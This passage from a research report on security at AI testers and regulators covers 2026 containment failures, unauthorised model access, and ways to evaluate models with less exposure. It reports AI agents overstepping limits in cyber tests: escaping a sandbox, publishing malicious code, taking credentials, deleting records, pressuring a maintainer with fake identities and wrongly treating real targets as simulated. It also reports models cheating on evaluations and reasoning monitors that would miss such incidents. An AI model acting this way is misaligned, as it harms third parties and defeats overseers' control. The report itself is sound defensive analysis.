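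Undiscovered breaches bias the record the other way. The thieves who hacked the SEC traded on what they stole, and those who hacked the EMA published it, so outsiders could see signs of both breaches. A spy who read the same files and kept quiet might have gone undetected. The OCC's intruder had access for 21 months and might have kept it longer if Microsoft had not been watching. Foreign intelligence services are among the most likely thieves of AI secrets, so the record probably leaves out the breaches that matter most here.

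Agencies also disclose breaches unevenly. American agencies must tell Congress about "major" incidents, but they decide what counts as major, and the OCC took nearly two months to decide. Insiders have also caused breaches without hacking. In an earlier OCC breach, a former employee removed more than 10,000 records, according to PYMNTS's *Office Of The Comptroller Of The Currency Disclosed A Data Breach*. In their letter, the trade groups mention a 2023 breach at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, whose inspector general later found that it had no defined process for telling companies about lost files.

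Calculating how often regulators are breached would require reports from every regulator every year, including years without a breach. Congress has required something similar of the OCC, which must publish a report on its cybersecurity each year for seven years from 2021. If CAISI, AISI and the AI Office each published a short annual statement of how many intrusions they had found, how long each had lasted and how soon they had told the developers, outsiders could start to build a record, though it would omit undetected intrusions.

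## Security incidents at AI testers and their contractors in 2026

Most of the security incidents in AI testing that came to light in 2026 were containment failures, in which a model under test acts on real computers or people outside the test. These happened at Britain's AISI, in an environment built by the private evaluator Irregular, and at OpenAI. Only one of the incidents was an intrusion, in which an outsider gets into a system or uses an account without permission. It happened in April, when outsiders used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor.

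A model that gets outside its test environment is usually still working on its task, and it may harm third parties without touching the tester's files, which are what an intruder wants. But some of the defences against escaped models and intruders are the same, especially limits on what can leave a network, so a containment failure is indirect evidence of how well a tester would protect its files from an intruder.

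### The AISI incident

On the morning of 28 July 2026, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began checking within minutes and found that an AI agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source software project, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). AISI declared a security incident and cut off internal access to its most capable models. Within an hour of the alert, it had ended every run and isolated the machines.

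AISI had been comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent must find a hidden piece of data. It ran seven models through them a total of 122 times. In 10 of those runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in 44 runs.

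In the worst case, Mythos 5 used invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept its code, and the maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm, though some actions had limited effects. For example, a suspicious member of the public opened the code in an isolated environment, which the agent could briefly access, according to a diagram from AISI's technical report (reproduced in Willison, 2026). AISI admitted that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being careful.

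The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, because real attackers have it, and switched off the developers' misuse filters, as testers often do. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems. No agent tried to break through that barrier or attack the institute, so AISI does not describe the incident as an escape.

The response was fast, but the detection was partly luck. The activity began on 25 July and set off no alert until an agent used Tor. AISI had no monitoring that watched the test as it ran, so its general security monitoring caught the traffic after the fact. A thief who sent files out over an ordinary web connection might not have set off the same alert, though these machines were allowed to use the internet, which made their traffic harder to judge than traffic from a server that should have none. AISI's three days to detection compares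 well with the nine days that Commerce's export control bureau took to notice simulated attackers, or the 21 months an intruder spent in the bank regulator's email, but the agents weren't hiding from AISI as a spy would.

Willison was surprised that AISI had not limited the agents' network access and called the result "entirely unsurprising". AISI largely conceded the point. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and was too slow to reconsider, even though on 21 July, a week before the alert, it had published its finding that models cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. Two weeks before that, it had also described using frontier models to search its own research platform for misconfigurations. That search could not have helped much, because AISI had left the connection open deliberately.

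In some runs, faulty instructions made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules. Nobody had told the agents what they must not do online. AISI's technical report lists this omission as one of five possible contributing factors, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

### AISI's changes

AISI promised tighter controls on internet access, real-time monitoring of tests, and a review of how it designs them. On 1 October it reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had done all three, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most of its evaluations. By then it had paused its highest-risk cyber tests for about nine weeks, although no attacker was involved.

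AISI also planned an independent review by METR, and in August the two were still working out its scope. On 23 October AISI published its own study of why the model had behaved as it did. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reran versions of the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were not real. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

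Some monitoring systems read a model's reasoning to decide whether to raise an alarm. Anthropic (2026) tested such monitors on a different Mythos 5 incident, at Irregular, and found that they would have missed it because the model's reasoning led them to treat the targets as part of a simulation. AISI's network controls don't depend on the model's reasoning, so they are probably a safer investment than any monitor that does. AISI (2026) similarly concluded that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

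### The open connection at Irregular

Irregular builds hacking exercises that developers use to test their models. On 23 July Anthropic began searching 141,006 of its past test runs for signs that a model had reached the internet. By the next day it had found six such runs, which together had compromised three real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that all six involved Irregular's environment. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration that neither company knew about had left the connection open. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding between the two companies.

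This incident did real damage, unlike the AISI case. Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials and several hundred rows of data from one company, and Anthropic later added that the model had deleted records. Mythos 5 published malicious code that ran on 15 outside systems and used credentials from one of them to reach a security company's database. An internal research model broke into a third organisation and stopped when it recognised that the target was real. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

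Anthropic told Irregular about the problem on 27 July, and two days later Irregular notified OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also reached the internet from its exercises. According to OpenAI (2026), one of them had exploited a real website with the same name as the exercise's fictional target and used credentials it found there. Irregular's mistake therefore affected two competing developers. They may have been running the same exercise, because Anthropic described the same coincidence of names in its Opus 4.7 case.

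The connection had been open for longer than Anthropic first thought. While collecting transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed. The set included a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months, whereas AISI found its own problem in three days. Anthropic could look back to January because it had kept the transcripts.

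Irregular paused the exercises, added safeguards and promised a white paper on containment. It argued that more capable models need more carefully controlled test environments, in a statement quoted in Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code*.

### The terms developers now set for testers

Anthropic also paused outside cyber testing of its unreleased models. It had resumed by 31 August, on new conditions. In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

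- Tests run by default in a sealed environment whose only outside connection is to the model.
- The keys that open the model stay outside that environment.
- The tester checks the seal before every evaluation and confirms that the task has a solution.
- The instructions set out what the model may and may not do.
- A monitor watches each run live and can end it.

The rule about keys would help most against a thief, because malicious code that an agent downloads during a test can't steal keys that aren't present. Anthropic's rules also leave the monitoring to the tester, so an agency could probably comply without showing the company its secret test questions.

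Banks responded to the break-in at their regulator in the same way, with a pause and then a demand for better security. Anthropic's pause lasted less than six weeks, and the company could impose its conditions because private testers and AISI depend on its cooperation. OpenAI announced a review of its own arrangements, including how it decides on requests for internet access or weaker safeguards and how quickly testers must report incidents. On 3 August, six days after the alert, AISI told OpenAI about GPT-5.6 Sol's actions. The bank regulator took ten times as long to write to bank chief executives, but six days is still a fifth of a 30-day testing window.

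### Outsiders with access to Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced the limited release of Mythos Preview in April 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that a small group from a private online forum gained access the same day. Bloomberg's source said the group had used the model regularly since then, though not for hacking. Bloomberg saw screenshots and a live demonstration.

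OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, attributes the access to a third-party contractor. Anthropic confirmed much less, saying that it was investigating the claims and had no evidence that anyone had compromised its internal systems, according to spbavarva's summary of TechCrunch's reporting, *Unauthorized Group Claimed to Have Gained Access to Anthropic's Restricted Mythos*.

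This case best fits RUSI's risk category of credential compromise. The group reportedly could use the model but did not have a copy of its weights, so Anthropic could cut off its access. But the attackers were apparently hobbyists, who rank as the weakest attackers on most scales, and they got in on the first day.

The case suggests that a model is only as secure as the least careful organisation with access to it, and in April the organisations with access included the NSA and CAISI. The case is not evidence that governments are careless, because the contractor worked for the developer.

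### Are testers the weak link?

| Incident | Whose environment | What failed | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | A contractor of Anthropic | Intrusion: outsiders used the model | Bloomberg's report |
| Hugging Face, disclosed in July | OpenAI | Containment: models broke out through an unknown flaw | OpenAI's disclosure |
| Irregular, January to July | A private evaluator | Containment: internet open by mistake | Anthropic's search of old test runs |
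| AISI, 25–28 July | A government institute | Containment: internet open on purpose | AISI's own monitoring |

Testers ran the environments in two of the three containment failures, and Anthropic says its internal security played no part in the Irregular incidents. Developers can also spend far more on defence. In spring 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, an effort few testers could match.

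The failure at OpenAI, however, makes it hard to blame the problem on testers. Several of its models escaped an isolated test environment by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw they had found, and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. AISI had left internet access open, and Irregular had failed to notice that its access was open. Disconnecting tests from the internet would have prevented those two failures, but not necessarily the one at OpenAI.

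Anthropic wrote in August that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Its monitoring had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". Anthropic had also written the misleading instructions for the Irregular exercises and could have checked the connection itself. When it reviewed its internal tests, it found misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a compromise outside the test environment.

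Comparing organisations by their number of incidents would be unfair to testers. Anthropic considers hacking tests unusually likely to produce this behaviour, because they reward persistence and are run thousands of times with the safeguards off. An organisation that specialises in such tests will therefore have more incidents than an equally careful one that rarely runs them. Incident rates aren't comparable either, because AISI had given every agent internet access and Anthropic had intended to give it to none. Ten of AISI's 122 runs went wrong, compared with six of the 141,006 that Anthropic first reviewed.

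AISI did best on detection and disclosure. It found the problem itself, whereas Anthropic began searching only after OpenAI's announcement. AISI also published its account a week after the alert. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security expert Schneier (2026) noted that AISI published the exact prompt, which OpenAI and Anthropic had not done. He used the prompt to argue that the models had found loopholes in the rules rather than broken them. In July, Anthropic described the Irregular cases as closer to an operational failure, on the grounds that the models stated that they were in a simulation. It later withdrew part of that account, concluding in a fuller assessment that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief and that they had acted recklessly.

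AISI's openness in this case is only moderate evidence of how it would handle a theft. Its job is to find dangerous behaviour in models, and the case mostly reflected badly on other organisations' products. If a spy copied a developer's confidential report from AISI, the institute itself would be embarrassed, and the developer might ask it not to disclose the theft.

Two months after the incident, AISI lost early access to some new models, a loss better explained by politics than by its security. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, citing Politico, reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep their September releases from AISI until American officials had tested them. A senior official explained that "they're American companies" and that the same policy applied to every new frontier model. By 11 October the administration had reversed the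 request, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

### Theft from government AI bodies

None of these incidents was a theft from a government AI body. AISI's agents attacked outsiders, Irregular is a private company, and the group that used Mythos Preview gained access through a developer's contractor. This is only mildly reassuring because, as with the regulators, undetected spying would not appear in the record.

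AISI has also shown how much a tested system can learn about its tester. In April 2026 it put OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a sealed environment on its research platform and tried to hide from the agent where it was running. OpenClaw still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

An agent with open internet access could send such details anywhere. If someone had planted a backdoor in the model, the agent could send the details to that person, making the containment failure an intrusion as well. CAISI looks for backdoors in foreign models, so it has particular reason to test them on machines that hold nobody else's files and have no outside network connection.

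## Ways to test models while handing over less

Most of the thefts described so far were possible because an agency kept its own copy of somebody else's secrets. Testers, developers and politicians have proposed three ways to reduce that risk: running the test inside a sealed computer that neither side can look into, sending examiners to work at the developer's offices, or keeping the model in a classified government facility. The third option still involves making another copy, but it would be stored somewhere better guarded than an ordinary office network.

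### Sealing both sides' secrets in an enclave

A developer can read the questions a tester sends to its servers, and a tester can copy any model the developer sends to it. A secure enclave is supposed to prevent both. It is a protected area of a processor that runs code on data the machine's operator cannot read.

The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip at the factory. The chip uses them to sign a report, called an attestation, that contains a digital fingerprint of the software the enclave is running. Each side compares this fingerprint with that of the software they agreed on, and sends its files only if the two match. While the enclave runs, the chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with a temporary key, which it destroys when the enclave stops.

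In 2024 OpenMined, a non-profit that writes privacy software, tried this with staff from Britain's AISI and Anthropic. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe the procedure:

1. AISI and Anthropic each set up a server for its own secret. Next to the real file, each put a mock version with the same format and invented contents.
2. A researcher wrote the test code using the mock versions, then submitted it with rules on how the enclave could use the real files and who would receive the results.
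3. Both organisations reviewed the code and the rules. They could also check the enclave's attestation before approving the test.
4. The servers sent the real model and questions to the enclave through an encrypted channel. The enclave ran the test, sent the results to the researcher and shut down, erasing whatever was left.

Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes, with everyone on one call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 71 seconds of that.

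The trial used stand-ins for both secrets. The model was GPT-2, which OpenAI published in 2019, and the biology questions were five rows of a public dataset. According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025), the researcher could see the model's full design and Anthropic could read AISI's test code. The trial is good evidence that a government institute and a developer can agree on a test and let an enclave enforce the agreement, but it doesn't show that either would trust an enclave with something valuable. The non-profit OpenMined acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that protecting real secrets on both sides was still to come.

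Google DeepMind took that step in 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced on 27 August that two outside testers had examined a Gemini Flash Lite model in an enclave on Google's cloud. The auditing institute AVERI used questions on subjects such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, drawn from a reserve that MLCommons, an industry benchmarking group, had never shown to any model. Singapore's AI safety institute ran its own private questions about harmful content in the local context, which makes the pilot the closest trial yet to what CAISI or AISI would need. According to *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), no enclave had previously protected one organisation's frontier-class model and another's closed benchmark together.

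A hacker who broke into AVERI during the trial might have found the model's answers, because AVERI's staff decrypted and graded them, but would not have found Google's weights. The theft of a chatbot's replies about self-harm would do modest damage, but answers from a test of hacking ability could include working attacks.

An enclave should also make a stolen login less useful. It runs code only after both sides approve it, so a thief with the tester's password would have to get new code past the developer's reviewers. Requiring approval makes testing less flexible, though. A skilled tester changes tactics after almost every answer, so the approved code has to be broad enough to allow this, which also gives a thief more room. Agents that need the open internet can't work inside a sealed enclave.

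### How much trust an enclave still needs

The main objection to enclaves is that they shift trust more than they remove it. Trask and colleagues argue in the 2026 paper that breaking the protection would require the cloud provider and the chipmaker to work together. In their trial, however, Google was both the developer and the cloud provider, and its services also signed and checked the attestation. AVERI also could not inspect all of Google's code. It accepted this gap because rebuilding the model's software from open-source parts alone would have taken too much engineering.

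Later tests could close part of that gap with redaction. The developer would show the tester most of its code but hide the valuable parts, and the enclave would check that the hidden parts use only approved functions that cannot send data out. The tester would then know that the hidden code can't leak the test questions, without knowing what the code does.

These weaknesses mostly threaten the tester's secrets, since Google's model never left Google's cloud. They would matter to an agency with classified questions about nerve agents. The agency could run the enclave on its own machines, but chipmakers don't promise to stop an attacker who can physically handle the chip, so the developer would have to worry about the hardware. A cloud company with no stake in the test would probably be the best host. Trask and colleagues designed the 2024 trial so that any party or an outside provider could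 host it.

An attestation also identifies the software in the enclave but not the history of the model loaded into it, so a developer could submit a tamer version than the one it sells. Beers and Toner say future systems could include a check against swapped models. They also point out that in OpenMined's trials so far, developers could refuse any research question, and they suggest that the law should require companies to accept important ones.

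The method cannot yet handle the largest models. The 2026 trial used a single NVIDIA H100 chip with 80 GB of memory. A one-terabyte model would need at least 13 such chips just to hold its weights, and the chips would have to exchange data constantly. Encryption can hide that data, but the timing of the messages might still reveal something about the model's design. Trask and colleagues plan to extend the method to clusters of many machines.

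The enclave slows the chips by less than 5%, a much smaller delay than legal agreements and code review cause. If a tester had 50 pieces of code and each took as long to agree on as the five-question script did in 2024, staff at both organisations would spend about 22 hours on calls. That would fit easily into a 30-day testing window, but real test code is longer, and developers would read it more suspiciously if their best model were at stake.

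### Examiners at the developer's offices

Evaluators can also go to the developer and leave the files there. In autumn 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to admit evaluators with access like an employee's. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) makes these "embedded evaluators" one of five principles for American legislation, alongside rules on risk assessment and auditing, and limits on the pace of development. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) dates the essay to 30 November. Stanton expects the prospects for such laws to change when Democrats take control of Congress in January.

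Anthropic had already started embedded evaluation without a law requiring it. In September, the company announced that it and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Anthropic says a team from METR began to receive employee-like access in October (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). EconoTimes reports that the six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on equipment the company supplies (*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

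This arrangement improves security because METR's staff can read sensitive files on machines that Anthropic already defends, and Anthropic can log what they open. Six more insiders add little risk at a company with thousands of employees. Working on site would also get around the air gap that the SL5 draft proposes.

Embedded evaluators also see more of a model's development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's models escaped their test environment, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo is taking steps to become an embedded evaluator, so it would benefit if developers agreed. But the timing argument holds regardless of Apollo's interest, and testing the final model in an enclave or on a government copy would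 still come too late to catch such a problem.

### Government examiners and their precedents

Some American proposals would have government officials do the testing. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would place a team of federal examiners at companies that develop the most advanced models, with full access to buildings and models. The examiners would test whether each model's safeguards match its risk and protect it from theft. The plan cites as precedents federal oversight of big banks and nuclear plants, and the Pentagon staff who work inside weapons factories.

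The draft SAFE AI Act, from three House members, would also put government evaluators inside companies, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Two rival bills would rely on independent verification organisations. Most of the SAFE draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months, but the White House has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026.

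Regulators have decades of experience placing examiners in banks and nuclear plants, and some of it is discouraging. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at American power plants since the late 1970s. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole almost through the reactor's steel lid. The commission's inspectors had offices at the plant but had missed years of corrosion. The operator later accepted that its employees had knowingly given the commission false information. An examiner at an AI developer would depend at least as much on what employees chose to mention, because a model has no physical parts to inspect.

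Examiners may also grow too close to the company. Carmen Segarra, whom the Federal Reserve Bank of New York placed at Goldman Sachs, alleged in a 2013 lawsuit that the Fed had fired her for refusing to change a critical finding. The New York Fed denied it, and a court dismissed the case. Rotating examiners between companies reduces this danger, but an examiner who moves from OpenAI to Google takes along what they remember about OpenAI's safeguards.

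The records that examiners send back to their agency are probably a bigger security problem than what they remember. The OCC's examiners work inside the largest American banks, yet its staff's mailboxes still held plenty for an intruder to read. An agency that examined AI companies would face the same pressure to collect copies. The SAFE draft would let the commerce secretary block an unacceptably dangerous model. The secretary would want evidence first, and would have to produce it if the company challenged the decision in court. The files most likely to leave a company's offices are therefore the ones about the most dangerous models.

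An agency could limit the information it receives by giving its examiners a standard one-page form for their conclusion, their confidence level and a list of the documents they relied on. The documents would stay with the developer unless someone disputed the conclusion. Bank trade groups asked for something similar after the OCC breach.

### Dependence on the developer

Embedded evaluators work on the developer's premises and computers, which improves security but makes them less independent. The company could in principle read their notes and see which problems they were close to finding.

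Evaluators' funding adds to the problem. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic pays Accenture but considers pooled or government funding better. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess, which is sensible, but a contract worth hundreds of millions of dollars could influence a firm's judgement as much as shares would. Anthropic also wrote in September that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

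Anthropic can require METR to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company cannot veto METR's conclusions. Both can be true, because METR can remove the details of an attack without changing its conclusion. But readers can't tell whether a redacted passage would have helped a hacker or embarrassed the company. METR could reassure them by publishing the number of redactions and a general reason for each.

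Government officials with a legal right to be on site would be much harder for a developer to pressure than contractors, because the developer could not pay them or send them away. Having them test models on the developer's own computers may therefore be the safest way to give outsiders deep access. As at Davis-Besse, though, they would have no sure way to learn about a file that nobody showed them.

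### Models in classified government facilities

The framework the White House finished in August 2026 relies on the government holding the models. Axios reported that it includes high-security storage, staff limits and access logs. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part in the review, which makes it harder to keep the group small. At an August meeting, the White House reportedly encouraged companies to share models as close to public release as possible.

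Handing over a model only when it is nearly finished limits what a thief gains from early access, since the public version would soon follow. But stolen weights would keep their value after the launch, because the developer sells access to the model, not the weights. Another drawback of late testing, which Apollo describes, is that the developer's staff may have used the model for months before officials see it.

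A classified facility has advantages that the other two designs lack. Officials can ask secret questions without showing them to the developer or trusting its cloud. They can also fine-tune the model and inspect its internals with no company employee watching, and the developer can't hide code from them once they have the weights.

Government laboratories have some experience with such tests. In 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the American nuclear weapons laboratories, tested in a top secret environment whether Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet could reveal dangerous nuclear knowledge. Anthropic had already released that model, so the test is only weak evidence of how well the government would guard an unreleased one.

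The strongest evidence against government custody is the theft of the NSA's hacking tools. In August 2016 a group called the Shadow Brokers began publishing them. In April 2017 it released EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Microsoft had issued a patch a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. In May, ransomware called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread around the world and disrupted British hospitals. In June a second attack, NotPetya, caused billions of dollars of damage. The US government blamed North Korea for WannaCry and the Russian military for NotPetya, but it has never publicly explained how the tools got out.

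The NSA had cleared staff, classified networks and more expertise than any testing institute is likely to have, and it still lost some of its most dangerous hacking tools. A model under test may be easier to protect, though. Hackers have to use their tools on other people's networks, which gives outsiders more chances to find a copy, while a model can be tested in one room. It would lose that protection if the NSA also used it in operations, and the agency has said it wants access to all the models.

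A stolen model would also be harder to deal with than a stolen hacking tool. Microsoft patched the flaw that EternalBlue used, which protected every computer that installed the patch. Defenders could patch the flaws a stolen model had already found, but the thief could use the model to look for more.

### The dispute over the secret framework

Nobody outside the government and the companies it invited can check whether the storage terms are adequate. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The executive order classifies the hacking benchmark but not the framework. However, a White House official said documents being unclassified didn't mean the administration would "broadcast them to everyone".

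The government publishes its catalogue of security controls and its construction standards for rooms that hold top secret intelligence, so it evidently doesn't think they help spies much. It could publish the equivalent rules for storing AI models and keep the locations, products and staff names secret. Withholding those details is reasonable, because a full description of the storage would help an intruder.

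The general promise of high security matters less than the details the reported terms leave out: whether the government must delete its copy after 30 days, whether an agency may use a model for its own operations, and whether the developer can read the access logs. A developer that took part may know the answers, but smaller companies that weren't invited to the August meeting don't, and neither do the allied governments whose own institutes test the same models.

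Congress could get part of the benefit of publication by having an inspector general check the storage against the framework each year and publish only a pass or a fail. As the earlier audits showed, a pass does not prove there is no intruder, but a yearly check would be better than none.

### Shorter logins and fewer files

Testers can lower the risk considerably without new technology or law. The easiest first step is to make logins expire quickly. RAND mentions 100 tokens a second as a possible limit on one account. At that rate, a thief could collect about 240 million tokens of answers from a login that lasted four weeks, but fewer than 3 million from one that expired after eight hours. The tester would have to log in again each morning with a hardware key, which takes a few seconds.

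An institute can reduce what a thief could steal by both requesting fewer documents and deleting them sooner. Suppose it runs 20 evaluations a year, asks for 30 documents each time and keeps them for five years (all invented numbers). It would hold 3,000 documents. If it asked for only ten each time, it would hold 1,000. If it also deleted them after 60 days, it would hold about 33 on an average day, and a thief with two days' access would get about 1% of the original 3,000.

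Both habits can make later investigations harder. Anthropic uncovered its January incident in August only because it had kept the transcripts. A tester that deletes everything after 60 days can't reopen a case when new evidence appears. One remedy is to leave the originals with the developer and have the institute keep a digital fingerprint of each. If a dispute arises, the developer hands the file over again and the institute uses the fingerprint to check that nobody has changed it. The fingerprint would be useless to a thief, but the institute couldn't use it to recover a lost file, so the agreement should require the developer to keep the originals for several years.

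Asking for less is hard because officials who haven't seen a developer's files don't know which ones matter. They could first ask for an index with a one-line description of each document, then choose which to request. The EU's AI Act already limits officials to strictly necessary data, and an index would give them a practical way to apply that rule, as long as developers describe their documents honestly.

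These habits work with any of the larger designs, and they are the only measures here that a unit of about thirty people could adopt within a week.

| Design | What a thief could still get | What the evaluator can no longer verify |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed enclave | The model's answers and scores after they leave the enclave; the evaluator's questions from its own server | That the model in the enclave is the one customers use; any code the developer keeps closed |
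| Examiners at the developer | Reports and evidence sent to the examiners' own organisation; whatever a bribed examiner remembers | That the developer has shown them everything |
| Classified government copy | The weights, permanently; all the test results | How the model behaved earlier in development and how the developer uses it internally |
| Logins that expire | Whatever the thief can ask before the login ends | Doubts that arise after the test is over |
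| Deletion dates | Recent files, plus new ones for as long as the thief stays | Old findings, if the developer has lost the originals |
| Fewer documents | The files the evaluator thought most important | Whether the files it never requested contradict them |
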